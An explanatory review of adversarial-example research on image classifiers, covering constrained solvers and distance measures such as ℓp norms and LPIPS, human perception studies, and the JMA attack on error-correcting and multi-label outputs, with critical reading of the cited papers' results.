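Alkhouri and colleagues ran BOSS with only one input distance, so their results can't show how the images would differ under another. Comparing distances requires a solver that accepts many of them, and the standard attack method handles only a few. Liang, Liang and colleagues (*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023) built a more general solver and ran it with ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, some less common ℓp distances and LPIPS.

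### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the maximum-loss form is projected gradient descent, which repeats two steps:

1. Move the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. If the result lies outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This step is the projection.

In symbols, x_new = P(x_old + γ∇L(x_old)), where L is the loss, γ is the step size and P is the projection.

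Projection is easy under ℓ∞ because each pixel has its own allowed range, from ε below its original value to ε above it, cut off at 0 and 1. If a pixel starts at 0.95, ε is 0.1 and a gradient step takes the pixel to 1.2, the projection returns it to 1. Under ℓ2, the algorithm shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 as well is harder, and making the two corrections in turn gives an allowed image that may not be the nearest one. An exact formula exists for ℓ1, but not for most other distances. The images within a given LPIPS distance of the original form an irregular, non-convex set, and finding the nearest of them is itself a hard optimisation problem.

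The method normally runs for a fixed number of steps, so it is also unclear when to stop. Liang and colleagues tested the version in AutoAttack, a popular package of attacks, on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They allowed 500 and 1,000 steps, compared with the default of 100. The default limit mostly stopped the search too early, and the best stopping point varied from image to image.

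### Folding thousands of constraints into one

The general solver is built on PyGRANSO, which *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) describes. PyGRANSO accepts any loss and any constraints that have a gradient almost everywhere. At each step it approximates the constraints as linear and solves a quadratic program for a direction that improves the loss and reduces any constraint violation. A line search then tries different step lengths until one makes enough progress, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. The LPIPS attack in *NCVX* takes eight lines of code, not counting the code for the data, the model and LPIPS.

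The quadratic program becomes harder to solve with every added constraint, and images add thousands. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which must stay between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues therefore fold the constraints into one. The violation of a constraint c(x) ≤ 0 is max(0, c(x)), and the folded constraint requires the ℓ2 norm of all the violations to be zero. For example, three pixels with values of −0.03, 0.5 and 1.04 have violations of 0.03, 0 and 0.04, and the norm is 0.05. The norm is zero only if every violation is zero, so folding doesn't change the feasible set. However, it creates sharp corners where the gradient jumps. PyGRANSO can handle these, though many solvers can't.

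The ℓ∞ distance needs one more adjustment because its gradient involves only the pixel that changes most, a difficulty Carlini and Wagner also met. Liang and colleagues replace the bound with a separate limit for each pixel and fold those limits as well. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports the effect on one CIFAR-10 problem. The solver finished within the ten minutes allowed only when it used both the separate limits and the folding.

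The loss is usually the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the true label. A positive value means the classifier is wrong. Liang and colleagues cap this loss at 0.01, which in effect turns the maximum-loss problem into a feasibility problem, because any image within the input bound is a solution if a wrong label leads by at least 0.01. Without the cap, the solver kept increasing the loss and was slow to bring the image back within the bound.

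For each result, the solver reports the constraint violation, which measures how far the image is from meeting the constraints, and a stationarity measure, which is close to zero when no small change would improve the result. The solver stops when both fall below 0.01 or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the step limit first, the two numbers help the user decide whether to continue. A stationary point can still be a poor local optimum, so the solver runs briefly from ten random starting points and continues the most promising run.

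The solver takes about ten times as long as AutoAttack's projected gradient descent on maximum-loss problems. On minimum-distance problems, it is often faster than AutoAttack's method. It also found smaller ℓ1 distances there, averaging 12.0 instead of 13.9 on CIFAR-10 and 408 instead of 435 on ImageNet-100. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the two methods did about equally well.

### Sparse and dense perturbations

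Liang and colleagues compare perturbations by dividing the ℓ1 norm of each by its ℓ2 norm. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one value changes, to √n, when all n values change by the same amount. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is 388.

They calculated this ratio for 500 ImageNet-100 images, using a model without adversarial training so that every attack succeeded. The ratios were lowest under ℓ1, higher under ℓ2 and highest under ℓ∞. An ℓ1 bound leads to a few large changes, and an ℓ∞ bound leads to changes of similar size almost everywhere. Under ℓ2, the perturbation also covers most of the image, but many of the changes are small and a few are large. The nearest points in the two-variable example followed the same pattern.

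The solver and the loss also affect the ratios. With the same distance and loss, the folding solver's ratios were more spread out than those of projected gradient descent. Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy changed the ratios for both solvers, but more for the folding solver.

Such differences are possible because a maximum-loss problem can have many solutions. In the two-variable model, the logit is 2x1 + x2 and the benign example is (−1, 0). Suppose the attacker only wants to raise the logit from −2 to 0. The minimum ℓ1 distance is 1, and the only solution at that distance is to raise x1 by 1. With a bound of 2, any change inside the triangle with corners (0, 2), (2, 0) and (4/3, −2/3) achieves this. Small steps along the gradient enter the triangle at (0.8, 0.4), and small steps along the sign of the gradient enter it at (0.67, 0.67). A search that maximizes the logit ends at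 (2, 0). All three changes are valid, but the last changes only x1 while the others change both variables.

In practice, the bound often exceeds the minimum distance. The usual ℓ1 bound for CIFAR-10 is 12, but half of the minimum distances the folding solver found were below 7.3. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to report the minimum distance, which is the same for all the closest solutions even when their patterns differ.

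### Cross-entropy against margin loss

Liang and colleagues also ran both solvers with cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a more effective search. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if all four searches failed. The CIFAR-10 models were trained against attacks that use the ℓp distances, and the ImageNet-100 model was trained against LPIPS attacks.

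| Images and bound | Projected gradient, cross-entropy | Projected gradient, margin | Folding, cross-entropy | Folding, margin | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 ≤ 12 | 0.97% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 ≤ 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ ≤ 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 ≤ 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
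| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ ≤ 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

For the folding solver, the choice of loss matters most under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, searching with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 90.8% on unaltered images to 88.7%, while searching with the margin loss lowered it to 68.2%. The cross-entropy search therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the images.

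Liang and colleagues blame poor scaling. The slope of cross-entropy in p is −1/p, so it gets steeper as the attack lowers p. The loss can then outweigh the constraints when the solver chooses a direction. The margin loss has a constant slope.

The cap on cross-entropy may add to the problem. Liang and colleagues set it at ln M for M classes, or 2.30 for ten classes. Cross-entropy reaches 2.30 when the true label's probability is 0.1, so some other label must be at least as probable. But if the model gives 0.45 to the true label and 0.50 to another, the image is already misclassified with a cross-entropy of only 0.80, and the solver keeps optimizing it anyway. The 2022 version used a cap of 10, handled the pixel limits differently, and reached 73.6% with the same model and bound. The 88.7% result therefore depends on the settings as well as the loss.

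For projected gradient descent, the results with the two losses differ by less than two percentage points in every row, and cross-entropy does better on ImageNet-100. Running several searches is more useful than looking for the best one. In the ℓ2 test on ImageNet-100, the best single search left 42.4% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 40.5%.

### LPIPS at a bound of 0.5

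*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) had already introduced three attacks with an LPIPS bound. The attacks use a version of LPIPS without learned weights.

- Perceptual PGD treats the loss and the LPIPS features as linear near the current image, calculates the best small step and then projects approximately back into the allowed set.
- The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, LPA, subtracts a penalty of λ · max(0, d − ε) from the loss and adjusts λ until the image stays within the bound.
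- Fast-LPA omits the search for λ and the final projection. Its purpose is to supply examples for training, where speed matters more than respecting the bound exactly.

Liang and colleagues compared these attacks with the folding solver on the 5,000 images of the ImageNet-100 validation set. They set the LPIPS bound at 0.5 and attacked a model trained to resist LPIPS attacks. An attack counts as successful only if the model misclassifies the image and the image is within the bound.

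| Solver | Success, margin loss | Outside bound, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy | Outside bound, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding solver | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.5% | 73.8% |

With the margin loss, the folding solver found an adversarial example for every image, so none of the feasible sets was empty. Perceptual PGD found none for 61.5% of the images, so a tester who used only that method might have called the model robust on them.

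The folding solver can miss examples too. Liang and colleagues used it to find minimum distances under ℓ1.5 for 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran a new search with each image's bound set at 1.2 times its minimum distance. The search failed for 13% of the images, even though each had a known adversarial example within the new bound. They also set the bound at 0.8 times the minimum distance, where the search should always fail, but it succeeded for one image, so the minimum found earlier for that image was too large. Under ℓ8, the search failed for 1% of the images at the larger bound and succeeded for four images at the smaller one.

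The bound of 0.5 is also very loose. Liang and colleagues estimated the minimum LPIPS distance for 85 images, and every estimate was far below 0.5. Success rates at this bound show differences between solvers, but they would probably be similar for a much more robust model. Comparing models would require a bound closer to the minimum distances.

Liang and colleagues' criticism of LPIPS-based training has a similar weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training against LPIPS attacks also protects a model from types of attack not used in training. Liang and colleagues respond that an ℓ1 attack with a bound of 1,200 reduces the accuracy of both an LPIPS-trained model and an ℓ2-trained one to 0%. But the minimum ℓ1 distances for the LPIPS-trained model averaged only 408, so a bound almost three times as large is of little use for comparing the two models' robustness.

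Liang and colleagues' evidence from sparsity is more convincing. Perturbations found under LPIPS had sparsity ratios similar to those found under ℓ2. Replacing the ℓ2 norm inside LPIPS with an ℓ1 norm changed the ratios, as did changing the solver. Training with one version of LPIPS and one solver may therefore miss perturbations that another combination would find.

### How well the distances match human judgement

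The input bound is supposed to keep x looking like x_d, but simple norms can fail at this even on handwritten digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair under ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, at an ℓ1 distance of 19.9 and an ℓ2 distance of 3.21. Noise that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 usually leaves a digit readable, but its ℓ1 distance is 235 and its ℓ2 distance is 8.4. Only ℓ∞ correctly rates the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the two digits. Goodfellow adds that ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

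Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) studied the question with human participants in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the study showed that ℓp bounds approximate human perception poorly.

In a small experiment in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw an original image with up to 20 misclassified variants and picked the five closest to it. Participants largely agreed with each other, but their ranking differed from the ranking by ℓ1 distance. The paper's attack replaces the formula for d with people, who choose the closest images in each round of an evolutionary search.

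Laidlaw and colleagues ran a larger study of seven attacks, each at three bounds. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They said whether the two images were the same, giving about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, some pairs were identical, and participants called only 4.1% of those different.

The share of "different" answers for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's average LPIPS distance when LPIPS used the AlexNet network. No other measure tested, including ℓ2 and SSIM, did better, and even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than ℓ2. However, a search with an input bound has to judge individual images, and this correlation is between averages for whole attack settings, which hide the variation between images. It doesn't show how well LPIPS would rank two altered versions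 of the same photograph.

In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang tested 37 attack settings with 3,700 images and 252 participants. Participants saw an original and its altered version for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would take the altered image for the real one 50% of the time.

Their own attack limits changes to the values of neurons inside a network. A fixed limit made the images noisy, because the same change can be minor for one neuron and extreme for another. The attack therefore limits how far each neuron's value may move within its distribution over the training images. Similarly, *SPAT*, by Swain, Kumar and colleagues, limits the change in the compressed code that an autoencoder assigns to the image.

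Against an adversarially trained network, one setting of the attack by Xu and colleagues removed the true label from the top five in 97% of cases, and participants took its images for the real ones 36% of the time. The ℓ∞ distance was 0.22. A standard pixel attack had to be limited to 0.02 to look about as natural, and it then succeeded in only 37% of cases. Images that people found similarly convincing thus differed in ℓ∞ distance by a factor of about eleven. An attack on colour and texture succeeded every time, but participants took its images for the real ones in only 4% of cases.

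The automatic measures also disagree with each other. *DASH* (2025), which combines existing attacks, reports average scores for four methods on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip | 0.939 | 0.0025 | 57.6 |
| RayS | 0.948 | 0.0109 | 30.1 |
| Square | 0.952 | 0.0160 | 34.5 |
| DASH | 0.959 | 0.0107 | 30.1 |

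Sign Flip is the best of the four under LPIPS and the worst under SSIM. It also has the worst FID, though FID compares the features of two whole sets of images and so can't serve as a bound on a single image. On these averages, Square and DASH would meet a minimum SSIM of 0.95, while only Sign Flip would meet a maximum LPIPS of 0.005.

### Colour, spatial and Wasserstein attacks

Some attacks don't use ℓp distances because a small movement can make these distances large. If a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The ℓ1 distance is therefore 40 and the ℓ2 distance is 6.3, about twice the distances between Goodfellow's 7 and 9. The ℓp distances would be the same if the line moved five pixels.

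The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material, multiplies each amount moved by how far it moves, and adds up the results. Moving the line by one pixel gives a distance of 20, and moving it by five gives 100. Projection is again difficult. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, whose 2019 attack Laidlaw and colleagues cite, used an approximate projection based on Sinkhorn iteration.

Spatial attacks move pixels by small amounts, and recolouring attacks change the colours across an image. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Laidlaw and colleagues measured such gaps in robustness on ImageNet-100, choosing bounds that made the ordinary attacks about equally noticeable to their study participants. The table shows the accuracy of models with different training, with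 results for LPA in the last column.

| Training against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
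| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% |

The ℓ∞ attack failed on 55.7% of images against the ℓ∞-trained model, while the spatial attack failed on 4.6%, although people noticed the two kinds of change about equally often. The model trained against LPIPS had the most even protection, but LPA still reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

More recent attacks set no bound on pixel changes and rely on the result looking natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of them. Three change colours, for example by shifting hue and saturation but not brightness. The other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test, since most of these attacks change colours.

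Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between real and altered images with an ordinary significance test wouldn't show that they look the same. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2, and all six attacks failed the test. They chose this margin because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much between simulated samples of participants.

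Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from this result. The attacks had to fool a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, so they probably needed larger alterations than they would against an ordinary network. Participants also rated images one at a time, often without seeing the original. Their ratings therefore measure whether an image looks unmodified, while the input distance d measures how much it resembles x_d. For example, a convincing photograph of a repainted car would look unmodified but differ greatly from x_d.

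Fazlija and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to rate the images. It consistently detected the altered images from four of the six attacks, so they recommend it only as a preliminary check.

### Attacks on the perceptual distances themselves

The network that computes LPIPS can have adversarial examples of its own. *E-LPIPS* describes attacks in both directions. The first searches for images that differ greatly from the original but stay within a small LPIPS distance ε. With LPIPS based on the VGG network, the ℓ2 distance from the original averaged 16.2 times ε. The second keeps the ℓ2 distance small and maximizes the LPIPS distance, which reached 3.12 times the average between images in the dataset, so nearly identical images were much farther apart in LPIPS than unrelated ones.

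An LPIPS bound can therefore accept images that look very different from x_d and reject images that look the same. The first error is more serious for an adversarial search, because a solver that maximises the loss within the bound may exploit this error even if the attacker does not intend it. *E-LPIPS* proposes computing the distance over many random transformations of the images, which makes it harder to exploit. This reduced the two figures to 3.0 and 0.63.

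*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tests whether a metric matches human judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third. Changes too small for people to notice often reversed the metric's ranking. *R-LPIPS* (2023) addresses this weakness by training LPIPS on adversarial examples.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) lists the same weakness in both LPIPS and the newer metric DreamSim. It builds a replacement from an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and reports better robustness than earlier metrics. It also describes LipSim, which trains a network to imitate DreamSim but restricts it so that its output can never change by more than its input. This guarantees a limit on how far a small perturbation can shift the measured distance, whatever method the attacker uses.

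## Choosing the cheapest acceptable output: the JMA attack

BOSS requires the output to lie near one desired distribution. An attacker who only wants a particular label has more freedom, because a whole region of outputs gives that label, and some outputs in the region require much less change to the image than others. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack, which looks for the output in that region that requires the smallest ℓ2 change. Its output condition is that the classifier must choose the target label, so it needs no desired distribution or bound δ_c.

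### One-hot, error-correcting and multi-label outputs

A one-hot classifier has one output per class. Raising the target class's score is close to the best strategy against such a classifier, because softmax then lowers the probabilities of the other classes.

A classifier with error-correcting output codes (ECOC) instead gives each class a codeword, a string of 1s and −1s. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each position. The classifier multiplies the output by each codeword, position by position, adds up the products and picks the class with the largest sum. Suppose that four classes have these codewords:

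- A: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- B: (1, −1, 1, −1)
- C: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- D: (1, −1, −1, 1)

If the output is 0.9 in every position, A wins with a sum of 3.6 and the other sums are 0. An attacker who wants B must lower both the second and fourth positions, because lowering only the second always leaves B tied with D, and lowering only the fourth always leaves B tied with C.

For this reason, researchers have proposed such codes as a defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that codewords that differ in many positions force the attacker to use larger perturbations, and that the defence uses a group of networks to make the outputs less correlated. It adds that an attack with a custom loss had already greatly reduced the defence's robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested the defence after another defence based on a group of networks had failed. *Improved Robustness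 Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that independent networks and well-separated codewords help, and *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes.

A multi-label classifier outputs a separate yes or no for each label, such as whether a photograph contains a car. With 20 labels, about a million combinations are possible. Tondi and colleagues give the example of making a classifier label a daylight picture of a car in the rain as a night picture with no rain. The attacker has to change several labels while keeping "car" unchanged, although all the outputs depend on the same pixels.

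### What a change in the output costs

Let z be the vector of logits for the benign example. The Jacobian J is a matrix that holds the slope of every logit with respect to every input value. For a small input change δ, the logits shift by approximately r = Jδ. An image has far more pixel values than the network has outputs, so many different changes produce the same shift. The shortest one is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

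Any other solution adds a change v with Jv = 0, which is perpendicular to this δ and so only makes the total longer. (Tondi and colleagues' own proof treats the matrix JᵀJ as positive definite, which it can't be with more inputs than outputs, but the formula is correct if J has full rank.) The squared length of δ is

‖δ‖² = rᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which weights some directions more than others. Here, a shift in the logits counts for less in directions where they respond strongly to the pixels.

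The attack then looks for the shift r that reaches the target's region with the smallest change to the input. With codewords c_i of equal length, the classifier picks class t if (z + r)·c_t is at least as large as (z + r)·c_i for every other class i. These conditions are linear in r, so they can be written as one system Ar ≤ b. The same system covers one-hot outputs, whose codewords contain a single 1. In multi-label classification with n labels, there are 2ⁿ codewords, but n conditions are enough because each logit only has to be on the correct side of zero.

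Minimising rᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r subject to Ar ≤ b is a quadratic program. Tondi and colleagues solve its dual, which gives each condition a weight λ_i:

minimise ½ λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0.

The image change is then δ = −JᵀAᵀλ. Finding λ is a non-negative least squares problem, which standard solvers can handle, and it no longer involves the inverse of JJᵀ.

With only one rival class, the size of the perturbation needed is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) uses this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong class. A targeted attack has to beat every rival class at once, so it requires solving the full program.

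The idea of leaving the output free is older than JMA. In *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021) start from the numerical analysis problem of finding the smallest input change for which a given output would be exact. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, describe the resulting attack as minimising the size of this change over all outputs in which the target class scores highest. Tondi and colleagues do not cite this work, but their attack extends the approach to error-correcting and multi-label outputs. QuadAttacK, from Paniagua and colleagues, instead aims for the nearest acceptable feature vector in ordinary distance, without considering how much the image must change to reach it.

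### A two-label example

Suppose that a classifier has two labels, "car" and "road", and turns a label on when its logit is at least 0. For an input change (δ₁, δ₂), the logits are

- car: −1 + δ₁
- road: −0.2 + 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂

Both labels are off at the benign example, and the attacker wants both on. The nearest acceptable output in Euclidean distance is (0, 0), where both logits just reach the threshold, but the one that requires the smallest input perturbation is (0, 0.6).

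| Output reached | Distance from original output | Input change | Length of input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.02 | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (0, 0.6) | 1.28 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

The input change that raises the "car" logit by 1 also raises the "road" logit by 0.8. To end at (0, 0), the attacker would have to change the input more to limit the rise in "road". The dual problem gives the weights λ = (1, 0). The second weight is zero because the output satisfies the condition on "road" by a margin, so that condition doesn't affect the solution.

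Now suppose the attacker wants "car" on and "road" off. Following the gradient of the "car" logit alone gives the change (1, 0), which turns on both labels. The smallest change that works is just past (1, −1), so keeping "road" off makes the perturbation 41% longer. Raising both logits by 1 takes a perturbation of length 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes one of length 3.16, although the two shifts in the logits have the same Euclidean length.

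### The full algorithm

If the network were exactly linear, one calculation would be enough. Since it isn't, JMA repeats these steps:

1. Compute the logits and the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Solve for λ and calculate δ.
3. Add δ to the image and cut off pixel values at 0 and 1.
4. If the classifier now decides on the target, use bisection to shorten this last change, and stop.
5. Otherwise, go back, take only a short step of length ε in the direction of δ, and return to step 1.

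After a short step, the algorithm minimises the remaining change, not the total distance from the benign example, so the final image may not be even approximately the closest one. Beerens and Higham describe an iterative attack that minimises the total perturbation at every step and includes the pixel limits in the optimisation. In their test of 900 targeted attacks on handwritten digits, it needed clearly smaller perturbations than the single-step version. About 30 iterations gave the best results.

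Beerens and Higham also restricted the input changes with their "adversarial ink" attack, which alters only a digit's strokes and not the black background. The easiest wrong label for a 9 was most often 7 (42% of cases) when every pixel could change, but 4 (63%) when only the strokes could. The easiest wrong label therefore depends on which input changes the attacker counts as acceptable.

### Results on one-hot and error-correcting classifiers

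Tondi and colleagues attacked 200 images in each test, with a random target for each image and a limit of one hour per attack. The 2024 preprint of *JMA* labels its distortion figures as mean squared error, but the formula it gives takes the square root. The values must be true mean squared errors, because one row pairs a distortion of 0.00024 with an SSIM of 0.916, and a root-mean-square change that small couldn't lower SSIM that far. The tables below give the square root of each average, on a scale of 0 to 255, as the typical change.

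The comparison includes an attack designed for error-correcting codes, from *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020). It also includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to the codes where necessary, and LOTS, which aims for a fixed output, in this case the average of the logits of up to 50 images from the target class.

| Classifier | Attack | Success | Typical change | Iterations | Seconds |
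|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one-hot | JMA, ε = 0.05 | 81% | 3.2 | 51 | 7.4 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.6 | 98% | 5.3 | 16 | 2.5 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 82% | 2.3 | 3,578 | 1,885 |
| Traffic signs, ECOC | JMA | 98% | 3.1 | 29 | 9.4 |
| | ECOC attack | 93% | 3.5 | 1,089 | 2,313 |
| | LOTS | 40% | 2.8 | 395 | 98 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 31% | 2.7 | 782 | 1,454 |
| CIFAR-10, ECOC | JMA | 100% | 2.7 | 15 | 3.1 |
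| | ECOC attack | 99% | 3.5 | 1,347 | 2,173 |
| | LOTS | 100% | 4.1 | 39 | 8.6 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 3.2 | 593 | 340 |
| MNIST, ECOC | JMA | 100% | 19.4 | 12 | 46 |
| | ECOC attack | 73% | 19.8 | 1,921 | 2,755 |
| | LOTS | 78% | 16.7 | 242 | 600 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 52% | 23.8 | 911 | 841 |

On the one-hot classifier, Carlini–Wagner found closer images than JMA at about the same success rate, but took 250 times as long. With error-correcting codes, JMA had or tied for the highest success rate on every dataset and was always the fastest. The iteration counts for Carlini–Wagner and the ECOC attack leave out most of their search for a penalty weight, so the running times are a better comparison.

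The comparison with LOTS comes closest to testing whether a free choice of output helps. On CIFAR-10, both methods always succeeded, but the typical change was 4.1 levels with LOTS, which aims for a fixed output, and 2.7 with JMA. LOTS is also not designed to keep the perturbation small, so the fixed output may not account for the whole difference.

Some of the paper's comparisons favour JMA more than its tables do. For CIFAR-10, the text compares JMA with a 49% success rate for Carlini–Wagner, which comes from the shortest run. The longest run reached 99%. For MNIST, the text gives JMA a mean squared error of 0.0023, but the lowest value in the table is 0.0039. The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have had poor settings, since its 82% success rate on a one-hot classifier is well below the 100% that Carlini and Wagner reported on their own networks.

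JMA succeeded on at least 99% of images against a one-hot classifier with 2,000 classes. Each attack took 160 to 446 seconds because every class adds a condition to the least squares problem.

### Changing up to 20 labels at once

The main multi-label test used VOC2012, a set of photographs with 20 object labels, and the InceptionV3 network. An attack counted as successful only if all 20 labels matched the target. The test compared JMA with a multi-label version of Carlini–Wagner, which adds a separate penalty for every label on the wrong side of its threshold.

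| Labels to change | Attack | Success | Typical change | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | JMA | 100% | 0.4 | 30 | 26 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.6 | 181 | 470 |
| 5 | JMA | 95% | 1.4 | 88 | 79 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 90% | 1.4 | 113 | 420 |
| 10 | JMA, ε = 0.1 | 56% | 1.7 | 312 | 397 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.5 | 88% | 4.2 | 245 | 278 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 72% | 1.5 | 776 | 2,184 |
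| 20 | JMA | 26% | 8.5 | 1,484 | 1,677 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | – | – | – |

For two labels, JMA with steps of 0.1 is about 30 times faster than Carlini–Wagner and distorts the image less. Tondi and colleagues describe JMA as both less distorting and about 64 times faster, but at the setting that is 64 times faster, it distorts the image more than Carlini–Wagner does.

In the JMA paper's own table, Carlini–Wagner changed 10 of 20 labels for 72% of images, although the paper also says this was out of reach for all earlier attacks. Its changes were much smaller than those JMA needed to succeed on 88%. The paper suggests that the extra images JMA succeeded on were harder and required more distortion, but that can explain only part of the gap. If JMA had matched Carlini–Wagner's average mean squared error on 72% of the images, the other 16% would have needed about 39 times that error. The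 larger step is a likelier cause, since going from 0.1 to 0.5 also quadrupled the error in the two-label test.

The claim is better supported on other networks. JMA changed 10 of 20 labels on every image with ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on CLIP. On ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner's best success rate was 59%, at an average SSIM of 0.155, so its images barely resembled the originals. JMA's SSIM was 0.916 at a success rate of 100%, and 0.984 at 94%. The Carlini–Wagner figures for the CLIP classifier are identical to those for the transformer except for the running times, probably because of a copying error.

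On the larger datasets MS-COCO (80 labels) and NUS-WIDE (81 labels), JMA again changed 10 labels on every image at suitable settings. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on at most 21% of images in MS-COCO and none in NUS-WIDE. Ten labels are only about an eighth of the total in these datasets, so only the 20-label dataset provides evidence that JMA can change half of all labels.

Random targets can also be inconsistent. NUS-WIDE has labels for both "vehicle" and "car", and a random change may turn on "car" but leave "vehicle" off, which a defender could notice. An attack called SemA-ML keeps related labels consistent. In two tests with consistent targets, SemA-ML succeeded on 20% and 48% of images, while JMA succeeded on all of them.

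### Where the method stops working

The linear approximation is accurate only near the current image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* notes that the success of multi-step attacks had already shown that ordinary classifiers aren't entirely linear over larger distances. JMA's iteration counts follow this pattern. Every run includes six bisection steps, so an average of 6.1 iterations on CIFAR-10 at the largest step size means a single update was nearly always enough. Changing all 20 labels on VOC2012 took almost 1,500 iterations.

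*The Odds are Odd* (2019) warns that repeatedly inverting a Jacobian is known to be unstable. The dual form avoids the inverse, but moving two logits apart still requires a very large input change if their gradients are nearly parallel, and the required shift may be impossible if J loses full rank. Tondi and colleagues report that this occasionally happened in long runs and made the attack fail.

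The very small perturbations may not survive outside a test either. A typical change of 0.4 levels is less than half the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so saving the image would round much of the perturbation away.

JMA also needs the network's gradients, but Beerens and Higham got essentially the same results on digits by estimating the Jacobian from outputs alone, changing one input value at a time. This takes one query per input value for each Jacobian, or about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and the attacker must be able to see the scores. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which the attacker sees only the labels. Its attack hides one label and leaves the others unchanged. It first blurs the object to get an image that meets this output condition, then uses an evolutionary search to shrink the perturbation while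 checking that the image still meets it. On two multi-label networks, the attack succeeded more often and with smaller perturbations than two earlier attacks of this kind.

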